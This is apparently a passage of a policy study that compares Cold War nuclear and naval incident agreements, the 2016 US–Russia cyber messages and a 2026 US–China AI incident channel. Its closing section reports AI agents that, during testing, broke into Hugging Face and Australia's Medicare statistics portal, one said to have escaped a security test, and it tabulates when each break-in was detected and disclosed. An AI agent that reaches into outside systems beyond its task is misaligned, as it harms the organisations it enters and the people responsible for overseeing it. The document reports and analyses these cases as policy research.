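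Article 1 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not list nuclear weapons among the sources of accidents that governments must report. Article 3 says only that governments "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. If a bomb broke open in a depot near a border and scattered plutonium into the next country, the convention would not require its owner to warn the neighbour. The 1971 agreement would not help the neighbour either, because it provides for notices only between the United States and the Soviet Union.

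The Soviet Union lost the submarine K-219 a week after the convention was adopted and three weeks before it took effect. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which would include the submarine's reactors but not its warheads. There seems to be no report of a significant release reaching another country, so Gorbachev's message to Reagan would probably have been voluntary under this convention too.

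A rumour of another Soviet reactor accident spread through Europe in February 1988, and both TASS and the IAEA denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Jittery at Rumors of Soviet Nuclear Accident*. The episode is weak evidence of whether Moscow would have reported a real accident.

### Secrecy and detection

The Sverdlovsk accident was much easier to deny than Chernobyl because the spores came down inside a closed city. Radioactive particles from Chernobyl fell on several countries whose own laboratories could tell from the particles' composition what kind of accident had produced them. American satellites detected trucks and roadblocks at Sverdlovsk, but this evidence could not establish whether the anthrax had come from a laboratory or from contaminated meat.

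However, the two accidents also differed in that telling the truth about Sverdlovsk meant admitting to a banned weapons programme, whereas Chernobyl was an ordinary power station whose failure broke no arms treaty. Either difference could explain why Soviet officials denied the Sverdlovsk accident for years but the Chernobyl accident for only hours.

Other Soviet accidents suggest that detection mattered more than secrecy. Schmemann mentions a steam line that exploded in 1974 at a nuclear plant in Kazakhstan, apparently without releasing any radioactivity. Moscow did not announce the accident, even though the plant was not a banned weapons site. It did report the fire on K-219, a submarine with many secrets aboard, which American aircraft could see. The evidence is thin, since the 1974 accident may have been too small to announce and the K-219 fire came after Chernobyl. Still, in each case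 Moscow spoke promptly only when foreigners could already see that something was wrong.

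## Later channels for cyber attacks and between the US and Chinese militaries

After Chernobyl, Swedish scientists could tell from the fallout that a reactor had failed, and roughly where. A break-in to a computer network also leaves traces, but they may lead only to a server in another country, whose government can deny any connection to the attacker. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear communication channels for questions about such incidents. By then, American and Chinese officers had been meeting for fifteen years to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft, but had not adopted rules like the US–Soviet ones of 1972.

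### The 2013 arrangement

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the cyber arrangement on 17 June 2013, after two years of talks between their officials. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help defend networks against intruders, would regularly exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. Either government could send a formal inquiry about an incident "of national concern" through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange missile launch notices and are staffed day and night. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line, which was to be part of the hotline system.

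According to the presidents' joint statement (Obama administration, 2013), the centers' new task was meant to reduce the risk of "misperception, escalation and conflict". The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, explained that such a link was useful because it can be hard to verify who carried out a cyber attack.

This was very different from sending launch notices, because a government that sends a cyber inquiry has been attacked and is asking the other side what it knows. The nearest Cold War equivalent is the hotline code for asking about unidentified objects on a radar screen. The receiver of that code had to reply, but the White House mentioned no duty to answer a cyber inquiry. There was also no defined event that required an inquiry, since each government decided for itself which incidents were of national concern.

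### The message of 31 October 2016

In July 2016 WikiLeaks posted about 20,000 emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body. American officials came to believe that the Russian government was behind the theft and was trying to influence the presidential election. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes their warnings to Moscow. CIA director John Brennan spoke to the head of the FSB, Russia's main security service. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in Hangzhou in September, and on 7 October his national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin.

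The same day, the director of national intelligence and the secretary of homeland security publicly accused the Russian government of directing the theft of the emails. Someone had also been scanning and probing the election systems of several states, mostly from servers that a Russian company operated, but the officials said they could not yet attribute this to the Russian government.

The White House first used the centers for a cyber incident on 31 October, eight days before the vote. It later confirmed that the message concerned "malicious cyberactivity" aimed at state election systems, according to CyberScoop. The message therefore dealt at least partly with the activity that Washington had not yet blamed on Moscow. McClure (2016), in *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling*, notes that it made no specific claim about who was responsible. But the message was also a threat.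 In it, the United States said that "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace," according to NBC Philadelphia, and that it would hold Russia to those standards.

Officials sent the message by the centers' email link, as the specialist blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) explains, though several news reports said that Obama had used the "red phone". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the link as an ordinary line for telephone conversations between heads of state. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, rated this false, citing a Washington Post column that reported that the Americans had used a template designed for crises.

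American officials gave different reasons for using the link. One told the Washington Post that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging", meaning that Moscow was supposed to notice the choice of channel. Rice told the Senate committee that using the link was not meant to escalate matters. She said the Russians had often objected that Washington was not using the standard official channels, and she wanted to take away that excuse. Neither described the link as a way to get information. Rice's side believed Obama had already delivered the warning when he met Putin in September.

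### Moscow's reply

The Senate committee knows of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side. Only three had any substance: the first American message, a later one with technical details and, apparently, a Russian reply. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said Russia had also been a victim of some of it.

Russian officials blamed the Americans for the slow start. Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, called the first request "vaguely-worded" and said that it repeated media reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). A request with evidence and specific IP addresses came only in early 2017. Nikolai Murashov, deputy head of Russia's centre for computer incidents, said that his staff analysed the data and sent an "exhaustive answer" before Donald Trump took office on 20 January,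 according to The Moscow Times (2018). He offered to publish the whole correspondence if Washington agreed. Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US* dates the first American request to 31 October, as the White House does.

If Khramov's date is right, the Americans did not send the evidence a Russian investigator would have needed until about two months after the election. They may have had good reasons to wait, because detailed evidence can show an intruder how its victim detected it. But when a government asks a question without providing evidence, the other side can easily say it found nothing.

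The Americans also had little reason to trust the investigators. Murashov's centre belongs to the FSB, which Obama sanctioned on 29 December 2016 for its part in the interference. The FSB would probably have sent much the same denial whether or not it was guilty.

Obama's officials thought their warnings had worked. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee soon after the election that the activity "seemed to have curtailed", and Rice saw no sign of further hacking before the vote. The Senate committee later found that the Russians had carried on. In October officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, looked for weak points in county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida. Days before the election they sent officials and organisations in Florida more than 100 emails containing malicious software, made to look as if they came from a supplier of election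 systems. Some or all of these emails probably went out after the message of 31 October.

McClure thought the government had succeeded if its aim was to deter interference with the voting itself, since there was no evidence that anyone had systematically tampered with the count. McClure may be right, but nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia had planned to tamper with it. The Senate committee concluded more cautiously that the high-level warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity".

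### An answer that nobody could check

In *Accusations of cyberattacks*, an analysis of the American charges, the Russian security consultant Lukatsky (2022) contrasts hacking with nuclear warheads in silos or squadrons at bases, where it is quite clear who holds the weapons. The 1971 and 1988 agreements relied on this clarity, and each side could use its radars to check what the other said about its missiles.

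In 2016 the Americans had no equivalent of the radar to check Moscow's reply against. They already had intelligence implicating Moscow over the emails, so they were not really asking about those. They were less certain about the election systems, and a truthful answer could have helped them, but they could not have distinguished it from a lie. The reply therefore changed nothing in either case.

The presidents had said the link was meant to keep one government from mistaking an incident for an attack by the other. The episode is not a fair test of that, because American officials seem to have been right to blame Russia. American prosecutors later charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with the hacking, and the Senate committee confirmed that Russia was responsible. The link could help much more if, say, criminals broke into a power company and the victim's government wrongly suspected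 a foreign military.

Even then, the innocent government would need to give the other something useful, such as records from the server involved or the arrest of the person responsible. The episode also suggests that a channel for questions should not also carry threats. A Russian official who received a message containing both a request for information and a reminder about the law of armed conflict could hardly have answered it as a technical inquiry.

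### Cooperation against hackers, 2021 to 2022

The two governments did better when they dealt with criminals. Putin and President Joe Biden set up a working group on information security when they met in Geneva on 16 June 2021, according to Tufts University's *Mutual Warning*. Khramov led the Russian side, and Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, led the American side.

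PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* reports that by September the two countries had resumed cooperation under their 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases, after years in which it was practically frozen. According to this Russian research institute, the Americans sent missing evidence, which Russian authorities used to begin a crackdown on the hacking groups Evil Corp, TrickBot and REvil. The institute is hardly neutral, but its account is more believable because it credits the Americans with supplying the evidence.

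In this case the request came with evidence, and the Russian government could act on it without admitting to anything. It could also show that it had acted, because the Americans could see whether the groups stopped attacking.

The cooperation was short-lived. Khramov said in April 2022 that the United States was closing the cybersecurity channel with Moscow (TASS, *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). He later said that the United States had withdrawn from the working group in March 2022, the month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (TASS, *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*). He did not make clear whether the closure included the 2013 link through the centers. In December 2025 he said that cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it to (Interfax, *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation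 could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*, 2025). The centers continued to carry launch notices throughout the war, so the working group depended on good relations far more than the notices did.

### The 1998 agreement and the collision off Hainan

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provides for yearly talks between the US Defense Department and the Chinese defense ministry, or more frequent ones if both sides agree, to promote "common understandings" about their naval and air activities. Pedrozo, who worked for a senior Pentagon official during the negotiations, writes that some people wanted to copy the 1972 US–Soviet agreement instead, but the State and Defense Departments consistently refused.

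The first serious test came in 2001. On 23 March a Chinese frigate threatened USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship in the Yellow Sea, and ordered it to leave. On 1 April a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3, an American surveillance aircraft, about seventy miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected but was lost at sea. The badly damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airstrip on Hainan, and China held the crew for eleven days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release.

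The 1998 agreement did not help the crew during those eleven days. Officers held a special meeting under it in Guam in September, more than five months after the collision, and a working group met in Beijing in December. This is unsurprising, because the agreement set up meetings, whereas the 1972 agreement also let either navy complain quickly through an attaché. Beijing did answer Washington's protests, but it mainly objected that American surveillance near its coast threatened its security, and argued much less about how either pilot had flown.

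The legal dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from a coast in which the coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources. The United States says foreign forces may collect intelligence there without permission. China regards this as a hostile act that it may prohibit.

Pedrozo thinks Chinese pilots flew more safely after 2001, and he writes that confrontations between the two navies became much rarer. But other Chinese vessels confronted American ships instead. In March 2009, three government ships and two cargo ships surrounded USNS Impeccable, an American ocean surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency stop. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of USNS Victorious, whose unarmed crew turned a water hose on them.

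Pedrozo criticizes the annual talks, saying that the Chinese used them to object to American arms sales to Taiwan and to surveillance in their economic zone, but never discussed the zone seriously. He was the legal adviser in investigations under the agreement, so he knew the process well, though only from the American side. His complaint that China raised surveillance is also a little odd, since the two militaries disagreed about surveillance. At the 1988 review, a Soviet admiral's complaint about American voyages off Crimea did a lot of good because the American admiral who heard it was willing to concede the point.

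### The voluntary rules of 2014

The two militaries adopted memoranda on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Mark Valencia, a scholar attached to a research institute in Haikou, on Hainan, discusses them in Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* (2018). The memoranda use "should" or "may" for commanders' conduct, where the 1972 US–Soviet agreement uses "shall". One leaves pilots to decide what counts as "professional airmanship" and "safe separation", so an American crew can report a dangerous interception that the Chinese pilot considers correct. Another provides for an annual assessment of the previous year's incidents, under the 1998 agreement.

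Both navies also use the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the navies of the western Pacific drew up. The chiefs of those navies rejected a regional version of the 1972 agreement because they thought such agreements were meant for political tensions between two countries. The code advises captains to keep a safe distance, make contact by radio, and avoid simulated attacks and the harmful use of lasers.

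Valencia points out that encounters between American and Chinese forces are usually deliberate. Chinese crews intercept American ships and aircraft to show that China objects to their presence, and a manual on how to avoid misunderstandings cannot prevent intentional interceptions. He wrote after a near-collision in 2018 between a Chinese warship and the American destroyer USS Decatur, and counted several more encounters since 2013. He called the 1998 agreement little more than an agreement "to talk about talking".

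### Would a 1972-style agreement suit China?

Admiral Timothy Keating recommended an incidents-at-sea agreement with China in 2007, at his confirmation hearing to command American forces in the Pacific. Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and Sam Bateman, a retired Australian naval officer, supported the idea after the Impeccable incident. Pedrozo wrote his 2012 article to argue against them.

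Pedrozo's best argument is that the 1972 agreement worked because both superpowers wanted their navies to sail everywhere, and so held broadly similar views of the law of the sea. Even their dispute over the Soviet coast ended in 1989, when Moscow accepted the American position. China, by contrast, wants American surveillance in its economic zone to stop altogether. Pedrozo expected it to use the negotiations to demand that American forces keep a fixed distance from its coast, and then to press for fewer surveillance flights and voyages until there were none. The Soviets also asked for fixed distances in 1971, but between ships and aircraft rather than from a coast, and they dropped the demand.

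Valencia thinks the difference over the law is a reason to have the agreement. He argues that the American and Soviet navies also found at their review that they interpreted the rules on territorial waters differently, and both governments accepted a compromise their representatives recommended. A binding agreement with China would force the two sides to discuss the terms they dispute. This is a reasonable hope, but the Soviet Union had a large ocean-going fleet that benefited from the freedom it conceded to others. Pedrozo thinks China might change its mind as its navy gains the same reach.

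Pedrozo also objected that the agreement would bind the wrong people. Between 2005 and 2009 most of the harassment came from China's maritime and fisheries agencies, which did not report to the defence ministry, and later from cargo ships and trawlers. Copying the 1973 protocol would not have helped, because it gave civilian crews no duties. Valencia has no answer to this, but the two countries could write an agreement that covers coastguards and makes each government responsible for boats acting on its orders. The near-collision with the Decatur also weakens the objection, because the Chinese ship was a warship.

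Some of Pedrozo's article is now out of date. He argued that the Chinese navy did not deserve the status an agreement with the United States would give it, and that such an agreement might help it win a larger share of the defence budget. China had no aircraft carrier when he wrote, though its first was due to enter service that year. By 2018 Valencia thought China might soon have a navy with global reach. Pedrozo also worried that a Cold War agreement would make the relationship look like a cold war. Valencia replied that perhaps it was becoming one.

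Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, argued that the US and China already had an agreement, "called the rules of the road". Pedrozo agreed, and listed other international rules that had not existed in 1972. He also listed promises that he said China had broken, such as a 2001 agreement to notify Japan before doing marine research in its economic zone. But he also accused China of breaking the rules that he and Roughead preferred, so this argument counts against those rules as well.

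The 1972 agreement also owed much of its success to its complaints procedure. The Americans and Chinese already had a place to raise complaints, an annual meeting that began in 1998. Another agreement might have given them clearer rules to cite, but not the willingness to accept a justified complaint. Valencia concedes that even a binding agreement would only make the encounters less frequent and less dangerous.

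### Why Beijing distrusts safety rules

Rules for safe encounters assume that both sides may be present. In 1972 this was a small concession for the US and Soviet navies, because each wanted to go on watching the other. If China agreed on how a fighter should approach an American surveillance plane off Hainan, China would find it much harder to maintain that the plane had no right to fly there.

Safer encounters would also remove one of the few ways China can discourage the flights. An American commander who fears a collision may send fewer aircraft or keep them further from the coast. If the rules worked, he would no longer have that reason to hold back. This is probably the main reason for Beijing's reluctance, and it fits Pedrozo's account of what China wanted from the talks. It would also explain why Beijing accepted the voluntary wording of 2014, since a pilot who "should" keep a safe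 distance can still come closer when his government wants to show its objection to a flight.

China does accept some kinds of notice. Its 2009 agreement with Russia requires each side to announce missile launches. Such an announcement does not legitimise anything that China wants the other country to stop doing.

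## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

China's 2009 agreement with Russia covers launches that China itself plans. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed on a line that either government could use to warn the other about an AI incident, which is closer to the US–Soviet accident agreement of 1971. By the end of November neither had published any rules for the line.

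### The talks in New York

Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September, according to Caixin, a Chinese financial news outlet. They were there for the eighth round of talks on tariffs and trade, but also discussed AI. AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems that summer.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) adds that the talks were meant to produce a shared view of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control.

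The idea of a line was therefore settled before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Washington on 23 September. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

The Chinese commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first US–China dialogue on AI. It said the meeting took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up work would stay there (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A trade mechanism is an odd place for a warning line, since the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are in the State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defence, whose officials deal with weapons.

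One advantage of the arrangement is that He and Bessent already meet regularly and report to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks, and at the September summit the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on launch notices in 1988 only when they separated the agreement from a larger arms treaty.

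### Two statements about one line

The White House posted the first official text, the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Beijing did not comment immediately (CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*), but it issued its own statement the next day. The table sets out the AI passages. The American wording is quoted from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the foreign ministry, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

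| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two countries agreed to establish them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
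| Warning line | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments are clearly describing the same line, which both promised to set up. But unlike the Americans and Soviets in 1971, 1972 and 1988, they did not sign a common text. Each published its own summary, so a government that failed to send a warning would not be breaking any agreed rule.

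The most visible difference is the name for the technology. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese foreign ministry still wrote "AI" in its account of the dialogue and the line.

"Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people in almost every field, which would not include an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a website. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so its officials would presumably count such a break-in as an "SI incident". If the two governments ever write binding rules, they will have to define the word, or one of them could argue that the duty to warn applies only to systems that do not yet exist.

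The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ABC News also reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management as an attempt to make relations depend less on the two presidents' friendship.

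### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the line at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings. He also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

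News agencies reported the sentence about warnings slightly differently. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. Report, an Azerbaijani agency that cited the official text of the speech, wrote that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents connected with "its" models.

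The extra word most naturally refers to the sender's own models, in which case the line is for accident notices. The government whose company built the model would report the incident, as the owner of a nuclear weapon had to under the 1971 agreement. Bessent's sentence would then not cover a government that finds an intruder in its networks and wants to ask whose it is. The Cold War hotline had codes for such questions. Neither version of the sentence rules them out or provides for them.

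At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called joint US–Chinese efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026). He gave no more detail than Bessent.

### What no public text settles

The public statements do not define an "incident". Bessent added the word "serious", which narrows the term but does not set a threshold. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in comments quoted by The Straits Times whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. A government would handle these very differently. For example, if someone stole a model from an American company, Washington might suspect Beijing and not want to tell it.

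Wu also asked who would staff each end of the line. Trade officials have led the talks, but nobody has announced that they will answer the messages. It is not public whether the line will carry speech or text, or whether anyone will be on duty at night, as staff are at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

Bessent's deadline, "promptly", is about as exact as "immediately" in the 1971 agreement. The 1988 agreement lists what a launch notice must contain, but no public text does the same for AI incident warnings. A government could meet Bessent's description by reporting only that something serious had happened.

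The two statements also leave out AI companies. Under the 1988 agreement, the government that gave notice of a launch also launched the missile. But private companies build and run most of the AI systems that could cause an incident, and their engineers may know of it days before any official does. Unless a rule requires companies to report incidents to their own government, that government may have nothing to pass on.

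Chinese negotiators seem to have recognised most of these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by Chinese state media, cited people on the Chinese side as saying that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. In a commentary republished by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item goes beyond the Cold War agreements, which had no penalties.

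Yuyuan Tantian is not an official spokesman, and it may have been describing what Beijing wanted rather than an agreed agenda. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought Washington might move slowly and California could try out cooperation first. A state government could exchange safety practices with Chinese officials, but it could hardly assure Beijing that an intrusion was not an American attack.

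### What analysts expect of it

Before the November meetings, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators.

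Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold. He thought the two sides would focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

The two thresholds would give different results in an ordinary case, such as an American company's agent copying files from a Chinese provincial government's server without damaging anything. Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but Chan's would not. The Chinese officials who discover the copying may badly need the warning, because an intruder that quietly takes files looks like a spy. But a trigger that covers every unauthorised access could produce so many messages that nobody receiving them would read them carefully. Chan may well be right about what the governments will accept, since serious harm is hard to hide and a government loses less by admitting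 to it.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents. A government that has ordered an attack will not announce it, although it might warn the other side about criminals who are using one of its companies' models. Sisson added that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. If trade officials end up running the channel, they would need a fast way to reach the military and the president.

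Triolo thought the line could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Protecting such information was already a problem in 2016, when Washington's first message to Moscow about election hacking contained too little evidence for a Russian investigator to use. A useful warning about an AI agent might reveal how a company's model works or how the victim detected the agent.

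Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, called a hotline "a step in the right direction". He thought it could help the two sides communicate if, for example, AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, since it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that receives such an assurance over a hotline still needs a way to check it, which Washington lacked in 2016.

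Others expected the talks to achieve little beyond contact. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's modest results might be close to the limit of what the relationship allowed. He believed cooperation was harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to think it can catch up. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

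Kelly and his co-writers argue in the rest of their title that *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Experience only partly supports this. The American and Soviet navies' annual reviews helped them settle complaints, but the US–Chinese maritime talks that began in 1998 went on regularly for many years without settling the two militaries' main dispute.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. China's account of the meeting nevertheless included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip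 row*.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then gave a narrower version, in which AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Under that version, a commander could leave a small strike to AI.

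No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent did not explain whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in the Czech article. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

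The understanding, if it is real, concerns conduct and does not oblige either side to send a message. It would also be very difficult to check. A captain in 1972 could film a Soviet ship that broke the rules, but an American watching a Chinese missile launch cannot see whether an officer or a program chose the target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the principle but thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defined which decisions must stay with people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

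### What the two governments will not do

Trump has kept the line separate from any limit on AI development. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He does not want to share the American lead with China. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said "we have to watch" the technology.

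АиФ, a Russian weekly, quoted him as saying at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to introduce certain safeguards jointly. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported only that the two countries could do so. Neither report identifies a safeguard. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage.

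A warning line is compatible with that aim because it doesn't require Trump to give up chips or research, which probably explains why he could accept it. But Bessent has said that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyber attacks. If American officials see an intrusion with a Chinese model as hostile from the start, they are unlikely to believe a message from Beijing calling it an accident.

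Beijing's position on slowing development is less clear. Trump wrote that leaving the technology alone was "China's position also", but there seems to be no Chinese statement explicitly rejecting a slowdown. Xi has talked mainly about human control, and said in Washington that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI "for good". China has an obvious reason to dislike a freeze, since it would keep the United States ahead.

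The two governments also disagree about who should take part. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the talks to give more countries a voice, because all of society would bear the consequences of AI. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" makes this unlikely for now, and a line between two governments would be easier to set up. But that line would not help a third country whose systems an American or Chinese agent had entered, unless one of the two governments chose to pass on the warning.

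### The November round and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised a round of dialogue in November, and it was due on the 27th. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the date, were preparing the round within the trade mechanism and had been discussing the agenda and participants. On 24 November, a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described the round as set for that month. Abiri thought the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

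It is unclear whether the round took place. No report of it seems to have appeared, though the two sides could have met without announcing it. Washington could also claim that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen kept its promise, because the fact sheet referred only to a "next exchange", which The Korea Times took to mean that meeting. An exchange between presidents would not have settled who answers the line or what a warning must contain.

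Meanwhile, the two militaries held talks on their own schedule. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Officers then held the year's maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how both sides had followed the voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks are limited, but they have a membership, an agenda and a date for the next meeting.

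Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks beforehand, Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). After Shenzhen, Reuters expected the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be settled in Miami, and did not mention the AI line among the unresolved issues.

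## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 tested against the Cold War rules

Although the United States and China have not yet defined an AI incident, developers and victims have described two of the 2026 break-ins in enough detail to test the Cold War rules against them. The agents known to be responsible all belonged to American companies, and nobody has reported a Chinese victim, so the test requires assuming that one of the victims was Chinese.

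### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

On 11 July, agents that OpenAI was running through an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face detected it within days, announced it on 16 July, and also reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model drove the agents or who was running them.

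OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face and admitted it publicly the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It learned this from Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

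The other case took much longer to come out. On 19 June (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

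The table counts the days from each agent's entry, using Australian dates for Medicare.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July (5 days) | Not until OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | About 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| Public heard of the break-in | 16 July (5 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
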